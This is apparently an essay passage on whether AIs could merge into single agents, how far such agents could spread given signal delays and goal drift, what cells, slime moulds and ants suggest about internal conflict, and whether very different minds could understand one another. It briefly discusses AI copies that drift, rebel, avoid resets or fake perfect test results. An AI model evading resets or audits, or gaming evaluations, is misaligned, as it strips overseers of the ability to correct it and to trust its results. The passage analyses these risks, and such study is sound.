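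This is a good reason to expect groups to become more like single agents, but probably not all the way. Contracts take effort to negotiate and can't cover situations nobody has imagined. The AI that loses 2 units tomorrow will also have a motive to break its word. Members that can't check one another's goals may prefer a procedure that works even if everyone is selfish and secretive. The oldest example is "I cut, you choose". Suppose two AIs divide some land this way. The first values the north and south at 50 each, while the second values the north at 90 and the south at 10. If the first AI draws the border between north and south, the second takes the north and gets 90. If the second AI draws the border without knowing its rival's tastes, it has to make both pieces equally good for itself, and it gets 50. Neither AI has to trust anything the other says, but the same goals lead to different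 results depending on who cuts, which should not happen in a single agent with a fixed objective.

Even a group that shares one objective may need members that don't look like utility maximisers. *Agents which are EU-maximizing as a group are not EU-maximizing individually* considers agents that all run the same algorithm but decide separately. Suppose two copies of an AI each have to hide a backup in one of two caves, and they can't communicate. A flood will fill one cave, and the western cave has a 60 percent chance of staying dry. A copy that wanted only to protect its own backup would choose the west. If both do so, the chance that a backup survives is 60 percent. But if each copy chooses independently at random, with a 60 percent chance of picking the west, the chance that at least one backup survives rises to 76 percent.

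*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies when every member would gain by joining a larger agent. It represents each agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, which stand for both what the agent expects and what it wants. To combine two agents with equal weight, it multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. Each agent scores an outcome by the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, and it benefits if the combined probabilities favour outcomes it scores highly.

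If there are only two outcomes, the agents can't both benefit from merging. Suppose one gives the first outcome 70 percent and the other gives it 60 percent. The combined figure is about 65 percent, so the second agent gains and the first loses. With three or more outcomes, both can gain. For example, two agents might each give their shared favourite 90 percent, while one gives the remaining outcomes 7 and 3 percent and the other gives them 3 and 7 percent. Combining them raises the favourite to 90.8 percent and gives the other two outcomes 4.6 percent each. Each agent's average score rises from about −0.386 to −0.381. The gain is tiny, and it depends on the agents already wanting nearly the same thing.

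## How large could one agent grow and remain one agent?

Two AIs that agree on terms and merge could then merge with others or build more hardware. But the parts of an agent can't send each other messages faster than light, so the further the agent spreads, the longer each part waits to find out what the others are doing.

### How long messages take

A mind that runs on electronic hardware might think a million times faster than a human. Even short delays would then seem very long.

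| Path of the message | Time at the speed of light | Time experienced by a mind a million times faster than a human |
|---|---|---|
| Across the Earth | 0.04 seconds | About half a day |
| Across a shell of solar collectors as far out as the Earth | 17 minutes | About 32 years |
| To Alpha Centauri and back | 8.7 years | 8.7 million years |

Millidge gave rougher figures in his 2025 talk. He put the delay across an Earth-sized mind at seconds, which is many times too long, and described the shell as several light-minutes across, though it would be nearly 17 light-minutes. He also said a mind that reached Alpha Centauri would take a few years per thought, which fits a one-way message, but a message and its reply would take almost nine years. He was still right that an Earth-sized mind could think at roughly human speed. A message could cross it and return about 12 times a second, which is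 within the range of about 3 to 33 decision cycles a second that Jacob Cannell's online essay *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* gives for the human brain.

A machine that thought at human speed could be 450 kilometres wide and still be as closely connected as a brain, if its signals travelled at the speed of light. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A machine that thought a million times faster could be no wider than 45 centimetres if it were to stay as closely connected.

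Cannell also considers minds that think a billion times faster than people. The core of such a mind would have to fit inside a desktop computer. Keeping its internal delays as short as the brain's, relative to its speed of thought, would limit it to half a millimetre, so it would need a design that tolerates longer delays. Such a small machine would also be hard to power and cool.

### Deciding without the centre

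Cannell measures message delays in the brain's smallest steps, which take about a thousandth of a second each. In prehistory, news took months, or more than a billion steps, to cross a continent. Groups invented words and customs much faster than they could share them, so languages and cultures split. Today a message crosses the world in a few hundred steps, and cultures seem to be converging. For AIs a million times faster than people, the same network would be as slow as communication was in the Roman Empire. Cannell concludes that at still higher speeds a singleton, or even a global market, would be unlikely or impossible.

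This argument measures delay only against the speed of thought. A singleton has to react before a threat becomes too strong, and many threats take physical time to build. If rebels on Earth need a month to build a weapons factory, the authorities can send and receive about 13 million messages, one after another, before it is finished, however fast everyone thinks. Delay matters more when the threat is software. A commenter on the essay points out that machines in electronic markets already trade too fast to communicate usefully with others more than a few kilometres away.

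At Alpha Centauri, only forces that were already there could stop a revolt in time.

Cannell also expects very fast minds to lose interest in space, because every voyage would seem extremely long to them. Commenters replied that an AI could wait, and that a single group that still wanted to travel would be enough to settle the stars. An AI could also switch itself off for the journey.

Distant parts of an agent therefore have to make most decisions alone, but they can still belong to one agent. A person's hand pulls back from a hot stove before the brain registers pain, and we still consider the hand part of the person because the reflex protects the whole body. By the test that Arbel and colleagues use, colonies light-years apart could count as one agent without constant contact, as long as they all kept working towards the same goals.

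### How quickly would copies drift apart?

Nobody knows how fast the goals of advanced AIs would change. Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-million chance per subjective year of changing its goals in a way the original would reject, which would be very stable for a human. If a colony at Alpha Centauri thinks a million times faster than people do, 8.7 million subjective years pass before it can get an answer from home. The chance that it still has its original goals by then is about 1 in 6,000. Two copies on opposite sides of the Earth can exchange messages in less than a subjective day, so the chance that one's goals change in that time is about 3 in a billion.

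The risk would probably change over time. An old mind might come across fewer and fewer ideas that could change it, or it might stay stable for a long time and then change suddenly when it met something new. Copies that changed their goals because of the same argument would still agree with each other, though no longer with the original.

Error correction can't prevent such changes, but the regular resets that Finnveden and colleagues suggest could undo them. Suppose a billion copies each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of changing their goals. Without resets, 63 percent would have changed after 1,000 years. If every copy returned to its saved state each week, about 19,000 would change each week, and the next reset would undo those changes. But a copy that no longer shared the group's goals might try to avoid its reset, and each reset would restore any flaw in the saved state.

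Audits might catch copies that avoid resets, as long as the auditors know what to look for. Distance also makes auditing harder. Cannell estimates that sending one mind of 100 trillion bytes across the Atlantic would take about ten seconds, even with all the fibre in use around 2011. To a mind a million times faster than a human, that would feel like almost four months. Another star system would need auditors who live there, and their goals might drift along with everyone else's.

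### How cells became organisms

Living things already contain enormous numbers of copies that work together. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described eight "major transitions" in evolution. After each one, things that had reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Biologists have since narrowed the list. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), one of the original eight, the change from primate to human societies, does not qualify because it did not turn free-living individuals into parts of a larger individual.

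In a "fraternal" transition, relatives stay together, as the cells of an animal do. In an "egalitarian" transition, unlike partners combine. For example, the ancestor of animals and plants arose when one microbe took in another. *The first major transition* (2026) suggests that egalitarian transitions are more common, if every mutually beneficial partnership between species counts as one. An AI that multiplies by copying itself resembles the fraternal case, and a merger between AIs with different goals resembles the egalitarian one.

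Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, uses a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton to explain why the first bodies had no internal conflict. A gene that makes a cell give up its own descendants to help its sister cells can spread if

*b* × *r*(sisters) > *c* × *r*(own descendants),

where *b* is the number of extra cells the sisters produce, *c* is the number of descendants the helper gives up, and *r* measures how closely each group is related to the helper. Cells that come from one egg are genetically identical, so both values of *r* are 1. A cell that gives up 10 descendants then needs to add only 11 elsewhere. If the cells it helped were only half as closely related to it as its own descendants, it would have to add more than 20.

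Conflict returns as the body grows, because each cell division can introduce mutations. A mutant cell that divides without limit, as in cancer, leaves more descendants in the body than its neighbours do, even though it may kill the body.

Bodies have several ways to limit such conflict. Many start each generation from a single cell. If an egg carries a selfish mutation, every cell in the offspring inherits it and has no cooperative neighbours to exploit, so the offspring does badly. Many animals also set aside their reproductive cells early. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does this after four cell divisions, so mutations in the rest of its body die with it. Other defences work throughout life, such as genes that stop damaged cells from dividing and an immune system that attacks abnormal ones. Salzet (2026), in *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution*, describes these as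 ways of enforcing a social contract among cells.

Some of these defences seem to matter more than others. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Those that set aside reproductive cells early had more cell types, though this pattern came mainly from the animals. Always starting from a single cell made no clear difference, perhaps because doing so occasionally is enough. *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, often reproduces by budding but sometimes starts again from a fertilised egg. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) notes that many organisms thrive with neither defence. But cells have become permanently dependent on a larger body only when that body grew by cell division, never when it formed from separate cells gathering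 together.

### Why cancer persists

Lynch (2025) points out in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that a single cell can start a cancer. If each cell had a one-in-a-trillion chance of starting one, a body of a trillion cells would have a 63 percent chance of getting cancer, and a body of ten trillion would almost certainly get it. Among humans, taller people do get more cancer.

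Yet whales, which can have a thousand times as many cells as people, often live for decades. The epidemiologist Richard Peto had predicted that cancer risk should rise with the number of cells. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that larger species do get more cancer, but that birds and mammals evolved stronger control over cell growth as their size changed. *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) objected that the paradox never meant that size and cancer were completely unconnected. Either way, a large body can survive only if each of its cells is safer. Similarly, if one rebel copy could do serious damage, each copy in an agent with a trillion copies would need to be a thousand times less likely to rebel than each copy in an agent with a billion.

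An animal would probably lose more than it gained from perfect protection against cancer. Defences against cancer use energy and interfere with other functions, according to *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (2025). Cells can also always gain by multiplying at the body's expense. *A phylogenetic review of cancer resistance highlights evolutionary solutions to Peto’s Paradox* (2022) reports that cancer has appeared in all seven groups in which complex bodies evolved.

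### Slime moulds and temporary unions

Some organisms unite only for a while. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as separate amoebae until food runs out. Thousands of them then gather into a single body. About 80 percent become spores, and the other 20 percent die to form a stalk that holds the spores up. Millidge suggests that minds might also join for a time and then separate.

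*Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) describes how easily cheats can ruin this arrangement. In an earlier experiment, researchers grew 24 populations through 31 rounds, thoroughly mixing a million spores each time so that a new mutant would rarely land next to its relatives. After about 290 generations, 19 populations had evolved to cheat their ancestor by contributing more than their share of spores and less than their share of stalk. On average, 31 percent of the strains in a population could no longer form a stalk and spores at all. When Walker's team prevented the amoebae from gathering, such mutants hardly increased, so they probably spread because they could exploit others.

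In the wild, amoebae mostly gather with close relatives. *Kin Discrimination Increases with Genetic Distance in a Social Amoeba* (Ostrowski, Katoh and colleagues, 2008) found that strains partly exclude each other, and more so the less related they are. Minds that united temporarily would have a similar reason to choose their partners carefully, because a member that expects to leave has a motive to save its best resources for afterwards, while a permanent member does better only if the whole does.

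### Are minds enough like cells?

Copies of an AI start out identical, like the cells of an embryo, and a protected master copy could serve as the equivalent of the reproductive cells. But identical copies can still be rivals, like the home assistants when each has the goal of being the one that helps. Hamilton's rule works for cells because evolution favours the spread of their shared genes. For copies of an AI to cooperate in the same way, its designers would have to give it goals that refer to the group.

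Rebellious minds could also be more dangerous than tumours. A tumour can't plan, pretend to be healthy tissue until the right moment, or persuade healthy cells to join it. But a mind, unlike a cell, can foresee the damage a conflict would do and so decide to cooperate.

Biologists also see only the successes because, as Bourke notes, lineages destroyed by internal conflict are no longer around to study. Many lineages failed before whales evolved, but a singleton might get only one attempt.

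It is uncertain how soon natural selection could act on AIs themselves. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry and two colleagues warned in April 2026 that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry report that their critic Boudry agrees about the danger but thinks they overstate how close it is.

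### Superorganisms made of copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how uploads could form a "superorganism", a group of related uploads in which each member will accept deletion to serve the group's aims.

Such a group could get far more work out of its hardware than uploads that wanted to survive, since those would refuse to be deleted. Suppose an upload does 10 units of work an hour when fresh, but averages 4 because it gets tired and bored and has to sleep. The group could save the upload at its freshest, run a copy for an hour, delete that copy and start another, and so get 2.5 times as much work done. It could also try out teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best students.

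Frequent deletion would also stop the copies' values from drifting. A government could staff its entire army and police with fresh copies of one carefully tested upload. In Shulman's most alarming example, a country can destroy its rival, but retaliation will kill 90 percent of its own population. Ordinary uploads would each face a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism would replace the copies it lost. If its hardware doubled every month, replacing them would take a little over three months.

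Superorganisms could use the same methods to keep treaties. Two that distrusted each other could form inspection teams with copies from both sides, and any inspector could report a violation. Resetting the inspectors would erase any military secrets they had learned, and limiting them to short public messages would make it hard to pass secrets out in code. Shulman thinks many superorganisms could extend this arrangement until it became a singleton.

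In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values tend to weaken as groups grow. For example, a brain is more united than a family, and a firm is more united than a nation. He also doubted that a mind's values are stored in a small file that anyone can copy separately from the rest of the mind. As parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, and detecting this could take a lot of effort.

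His examples come from minds that nobody could copy or reset, so they are weak evidence against the methods Shulman proposes. Hanson's point about specialisation is harder to answer. Suppose the best all-round upload scores 80 at each of three jobs, while specialists score 100. A group that uses only the all-rounder produces 240 units instead of 300, so its unity has to raise output by 25 percent to match the specialists. If the group lets copies specialise over many years, it may be unable to merge what they have learned back into one mind.

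Bodies avoid part of this problem, because liver cells and nerve cells do different jobs with the same genes. But when an animal dies, most of its cells' adaptations are lost, and its offspring start again from one cell. A superorganism could do better by having each specialist write down its discoveries before it is deleted, though it would still lose any skill the specialist could not put into words.

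Hanson thinks property rights and contracts could provide most of the same benefits. An upload could agree, before copying itself, that each copy will shut down when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Someone would have to enforce that contract, while a group with shared values might not need an enforcer. Hanson accepts that all the workers in one type of job may be copies of the same highly trained upload, but he sees no reason for this unity to spread to a whole civilisation.

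### Could a singleton rot from within?

A company that makes bad products loses customers to its rivals. A singleton has no rivals, so if it also suppressed all competition among its parts, it might face no pressure to notice and replace the parts that worked badly. It could become steadily less competent until an accident or a small rebellion destroyed it. But if it let its parts compete, the competition would favour those best at looking after themselves.

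Certain ants may show what happens when a society grows too large. They form supercolonies, networks of nests that freely exchange workers and queens. In the American supercolony of the tawny crazy ant, nestmates are on average no more closely related than strangers, according to *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva*. Supercolonies grow quickly and drive out native ants. But *Genetic clusters and sex-biased gene flow in a unicolonial Formica ant* explains that if workers help strangers, selection should favour selfish females that become queens instead of workers. No known ant species lives only in supercolonies, and the trait appears on just a few scattered branches of the ant family tree, so biologists suspect that it repeatedly evolves and then dies out.

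The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody has watched a supercolony decay over evolutionary time. Supercolonies can also consist of close relatives, as in the yellow crazy ant, which makes selfishness less likely to evolve. But *Societies Drifting Apart* found that separate supercolonies of this ant already differ in their genes and body chemicals, and predicts that they will diverge further the longer they stay isolated. Distant colonies of an agent's copies could also diverge from one another, even if each colony remained united.

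A singleton might avoid decay by running contests among its copies. The human immune system does something similar when it multiplies whichever cells bind best to an invader. But contests reward anything that produces a high score, including cheating. Suppose one copy in 10,000 can fake a perfect result. If a singleton picks the best of 100 copies, the chance that they include a cheat is about 1 percent. If it picks the best of 100,000, it will almost certainly choose a cheat, so it needs better tests as it compares more copies.

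Decay is also less urgent without outside enemies. An inefficient singleton can survive as long as it stays stronger than any group of its own parts and can handle natural disasters. But this gives it a reason to keep those parts weak, which could make the decay worse.

### The largest possible agent

An agent's maximum size depends on what holds it together, and the table lists three possibilities. The last row again assumes a one-in-a-million chance per subjective year that goals change.

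| What makes it one agent | Limit at human speed | Limit at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Its parts are as closely connected as those of a brain | 450 kilometres across | 45 centimetres across |
| The centre can hear of a revolt and send orders to local forces within a month | 15 light-days from the centre | 15 light-days from the centre |
| A part has less than a 1 percent chance of changing its goals before it can get an answer from the centre | 5,000 light-years from the centre | 0.005 light-years from the centre |

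Fifteen light-days is about 85 times the distance to Neptune but less than a hundredth of the distance to the nearest star. A single government could therefore plausibly cover the whole solar system. Beyond the solar system, an agent would have to rely on its parts to keep their goals without supervision.

The last limit is inversely proportional to both the speed of thought and the rate of drift. A fast agent could therefore reach 5,000 light-years if it made its goals a million times more stable. If its goals never changed, signal delay would not limit its size. The number of copies also matters, because each new one might rebel. Hanson's objections suggest a much smaller agent, perhaps one for each type of job, unless shared values are much easier to maintain than he expects.

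Thinking more slowly would also let an agent spread further before its parts drifted apart. An agent with no rivals could safely do this, but one with fast competitors, or fast rebels among its own copies, might not have time.

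## Could very different minds understand one another?

Colonies that lose touch for thousands of years could end up with minds as different as those of two species. AIs that began with different designs might differ even more. Such agents could leave each other alone without understanding each other, but they could only bargain if each had some idea of what the other believes and wants.

### Why aliens might think like people

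Aliens would be the hardest case, because people share no ancestors, teachers or culture with them. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people and aliens could converse anyway, as long as both wanted to, but he admitted that his two arguments were "very weak".

Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and has to represent objects, causes and goals to manage these resources. A scene with 50 features, each either present or absent, can take about a quadrillion forms. A mind that stored whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. If it instead divides the scene into ten objects with five features each, each object has only 32 possible forms, and what it learns about one tree helps with the next.

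Minsky's second argument, which he called the sparseness principle, was that when fairly simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical. He based this partly on a search through Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a short list of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow started with the simplest machines but did not get far, because the number of machines grows very quickly with the number of internal states. By one common count, there are 64 machines with one state, about 20,000 with two and nearly 17 million with three.

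Of the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer, which is a basic form of counting. Minsky concluded that any mind that searches through simple processes will discover ordinary counting long before it discovers any rival system.

Two minds are more likely to arrive at the same idea if its shortest recipe is much shorter than that of any alternative. Suppose the shortest recipe for counting is 20 bits long and the shortest for an alternative is 60. There are about a million 20-bit recipes and a million trillion 60-bit recipes, so a blind search that starts with short recipes will find ordinary counting roughly a trillion times sooner. But if the alternative takes only 21 bits, two minds could easily settle on different systems.

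Arithmetic seems to have no close alternatives. Minsky asked what would happen if 139 and 145 were the same number. Then 6 would have to equal 0, and 4 plus 5 would equal 3, which would make the system useless for keeping track of sheep or spaceships. A small change to arithmetic ruins it, so two minds that both count things probably count them the same way.

The search is weaker evidence about other ideas. A few thousand tiny machines include nothing like a concept of property or a promise, and writing the rules differently would change which machines are the simplest. Evolution also builds on what a creature can already do rather than working through a list of all possible programs. Minsky suspected that objects, causes and goals are as isolated as arithmetic, but he warned that people are bad at judging which of their ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but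 takes very complex machinery in the brain. He also expected sparseness to fail at some point, because complicated things can have many variations.

He made a larger concession that his arguments might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. People might be unable to sympathise with what mattered to aliens who had evolved far beyond them. He still hoped to communicate with the parts of the aliens' minds that kept track of space and time, which might serve as a "universal currency".

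Advanced agents would be well past those early stages, so the concession applies to many of the cases that matter most here. But two agents that want to divide up galaxies need few shared concepts beyond numbers, places and times, so they might manage it even if they found everything else about each other baffling.

### Understanding in principle and in practice

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that any mind able to create explanations can in principle understand whatever another such mind can explain. He compares these minds to universal computers, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. In his view, a superhuman AI might think faster and remember more, but it would have no ideas that people could never understand. People could also add to their own speed and memory, as they already do with paper and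 computers.

Alan Turing proved the part about computers in 1936, but extending it to minds is a conjecture. Carrying out a program is different from understanding it. In a 1980 thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese. He could give perfect answers without knowing what any of them meant. Deutsch might reply that Searle could study the instructions and work out why they succeed, but we can't infer from universality how long that would take.

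If Wolfram is right, two systems can be equally sophisticated computationally and still have nothing to discuss. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he argues that swirling patterns on some distant planet could be as computationally sophisticated as everything on Earth, and he calls them "alien intelligence". Minsky had refused to call storms and streams intelligent because they do not seem to solve the kinds of problems that people think require intelligence.

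Many explanations could be impossible to follow simply because they would take too long to read. The table shows how long it would take to read explanations of different lengths at 250 words a minute without stopping.

| Length of the explanation | Time for a human reader | Time for a reader a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| A million words | 2.8 days | A quarter of a second |
| A billion words | 7.6 years | 4 minutes |
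| A trillion words | 7,600 years | 2.8 days |

If an AI changed its plans every week and each plan took a billion words to explain, its human partners would always be years behind. *Re: The Singularity*, an email from 1998, argues that a greater mind would be understandable in principle and eventually in detail, but that the details might be obsolete by then. It compares this to an old processor trying to crack encryption keys that a much newer one replaces every day.

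A good summary would help, but some facts may not have one. Computers worked backwards through every possible position and found a chess endgame in which one side can force checkmate in 549 moves. Anyone can confirm that each move is legal, but many make little sense even to strong players. The win may have no explanation much shorter than the list of positions.

A weaker mind can sometimes check a result that it could not have found. For example, a computer can multiply two very long prime numbers almost instantly, but finding them from their product may take longer than anyone can wait. An agent that cannot follow its partner's thinking could still accept a deal if it could check the important claims in this way.

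### Minds that drift out of reach

The philosopher David Roden thinks that being able to understand very different minds in principle may be of little use in practice. In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (2011), he counts AIs and uploads, as well as children, as descendants of humanity. His disconnection thesis is that these descendants might split off from the network of people, tools and institutions that produced them. People might then be unable to follow the descendants' thoughts or judge their lives by any shared standard.

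*The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) describes hypothetical minds that share rich thoughts directly, without words. They might stop needing language, and eventually stop having beliefs that a sentence could express, such as the belief that snow is white. People usually predict one another by working out what the other person believes and wants, and that method might not work on such minds. Roden also suggests that some minds might not experience themselves as lasting individuals. It would be hard to know what a promise from one of them meant, or who had to keep it.

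Speed could cause a split too. Roden takes an example from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade so quickly that nobody with a human-like stream of consciousness can take part.

One objection comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that the idea of a completely untranslatable language makes no sense, because if nobody could interpret any of it, there would be no reason to think it was a language. Roden answers that this shows, at most, that somebody could interpret such minds, and that the interpreter might not be human.

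Roden has moved some way towards Deutsch's position. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010), he described posthumans as possibly "unintelligible in human terms". A year later, he wrote that only the laws of nature clearly limit what people could come to understand, since new technology might connect them to minds that are now inaccessible. He and Deutsch now disagree mostly about whether anyone would build those connections in time.

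Roden's examples show that a split is possible, but not how likely it is. He thinks nobody can know in advance what would cause one, so his thesis is hard to test in time for the answer to be useful. He concludes that people who want to evaluate posthuman lives have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them. That would be a drastic experiment, because people may be unable to reverse it if they dislike the result.

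The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett gives a more specific reason for pessimism in *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2021). He argues that listeners work out what a speaker means by coming up with a reason for the speaker's behaviour, which requires similar drives and experiences. A traveller who points at an empty cup gets a drink because everyone nearby has been thirsty. An AI with drives that no human has felt might act for reasons that people would not notice, let alone guess.

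Bennett adds that an efficient message looks like noise. A sender can save energy by leaving out whatever the receiver can already predict, and what remains seems random to anyone else. This is mainly a problem for eavesdroppers, because a sender who wants strangers to understand can repeat information, start with simple arithmetic and point to things that both sides can see.

Honeybees are a useful test of Bennett's argument. The biologist Karl von Frisch worked out in the 1940s that a returning forager dances to tell other bees where it found food. The angle of the dance gives the direction relative to the Sun, and its duration gives the distance. Von Frisch didn't need to be closely similar to a bee to decode the dance, but he knew what it was to look for food, and he could watch where the bees flew next. A goal with no visible results and no counterpart in human life would have been much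 harder to decode.

### Comprehension can run one way

Understanding between very different minds can be one-sided. Von Frisch, for example, learned a great deal about bees, which learned nothing about him. Some writers expect a superhuman mind to be to humans as humans are to insects, which would make trying to predict it hopeless.

On the Extropians email list (1998), a forum about future technology, the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that insects probably do not understand anything in the way people do. The insect analogy therefore cannot show that human understanding would fail. Insects do have a simple model of the world, built into them by evolution, and Finney asked how well this model works when they deal with humans.

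Finney thought an insect's model of humans worked reasonably well. A butterfly flies away from large animals, and some people do try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people, often harming them. These insects don't understand cities, but each can predict the few things about humans that its model covers. Finney suggested that people might predict superhuman minds in the same limited way, perhaps by reasoning about selection and evolution, as Hanson does.

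Finney's examples are mostly insects that survived. The dodo had no fear of people and went extinct within about a century of people reaching Mauritius. A simple model can work for millions of years and then fail completely. For example, a butterfly that avoids nets has no defence against a farmer who ploughs up its meadow. Unlike butterflies, people can reason about dangers they have never met, but they too could overlook something outside their model.

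A one-sided gap in understanding matters more in some situations than in others. In a pure contest, the party that understands less can sometimes protect itself by acting at random. If it rolls a die to choose between rock, paper and scissors, it will break even on average against any opponent that cannot foresee the roll. Protecting itself is harder in bargaining. Suppose a seller will accept any price above 20 and a buyer would pay up to 100. If the buyer can read the seller's mind, it can offer 21 and claim that it cannot afford more. A seller that could read the buyer's mind would know this was false and could hold out for 60.

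The weaker party also cannot tell whether the stronger one plans to keep its promises, while the stronger party may know exactly when the weaker one will break a promise.

### Do AI models form the same concepts?

Current AI systems offer some evidence on whether different minds develop similar concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, and the hypothesis treats pictures and text as such shadows.

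A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The numbers from two networks can't be compared directly, so researchers compare which items each network places close together. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture-caption pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were the same. Three matches out of ten give a pair a score of 0.3, and the overall score is the average across all pairs. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

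Language models that were better at predicting text resembled vision models more closely. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, meaning the two shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

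They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. The last reason resembles Minsky's sparseness principle, but it concerns how networks learn and does not depend on a list of all possible programs.

They also showed mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn which observations tend to occur together. For two observations *a* and *b*, such a network ends up measuring

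log[P(*a* and *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))].

Suppose 1 percent of scenes contain a sunset, 10 percent contain the sea and 0.5 percent contain both. If the two were unrelated, only 0.1 percent would contain both. The actual share is 5 times that, and the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6. A network trained on photographs and one trained on descriptions of the same scenes arrive at the same number, as long as neither kind of data leaves anything out.

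Real data always leave something out. Huh and colleagues note that no picture can easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture a total solar eclipse. They add that specialised systems might find their own shortcuts. They also point out that researchers often try to make AI resemble human thinking, which could partly explain why today's models converge.

### What later tests found

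*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more similar than they are. Larger networks represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists produce more chance resemblance on many measures. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 and 40 layers allow 1,200 comparisons, so deeper networks have more chances to match well by chance.

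To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole search many times. They counted only the similarity that exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores. If the real score is 0.30 and the threshold from shuffling is 0.20, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.125.

After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. On one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When only nearest neighbours were compared, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items were close to each other, but not on how far apart they were.

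*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions, a vision model can find a car seen from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The table gives their scores for one pair of models.

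| Neighbours counted | Share in common among 1,024 items | Share in common among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest one | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| The nearest ten | 13.5% | 0.8% |
| The nearest 1 percent | About 13% | About the same |

In the larger collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared about 35 to 62 percent of their neighbours. Models can therefore agree in fine detail, but the vision models and language models did not agree this closely with each other. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

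They compare the two kinds of model to animals with different senses. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll wrote that a tick lives in a world of warmth and a bat in a world of echoes, and that these worlds may overlap only partly.

The choice of captions explains some of the disagreement. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a recent vision model. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its similarity to the vision model was 0.46. With careful descriptions written by people, it was 0.66, and 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with similarity to the vision model, perhaps because mathematics depends less on what things look like.

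With the better captions, similarity between vision and language models passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. However, Herbst and colleagues again used samples of 1,024 items, so their result supports convergence on broad categories but does not answer the objection about fine detail.

Captions can also make similar models look different. Two people who describe the same kitchen may mention different things, and a language model that reacts strongly to those differences will match the picture less well. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats the measured similarity as the true similarity multiplied by the reliability of each kind of data. If the true similarity is 0.5 and the captions are 60 percent reliable, a test with perfectly reliable pictures will measure 0.3. Correcting for unreliable captions changed some rankings.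 A language model with 22 million parameters beat every model with 7 billion on raw scores, but fell behind one family of larger models on video clips after the correction.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about what the models are converging on, and that the link between the models' ability and their similarity appears only on the nearest-neighbour measure.

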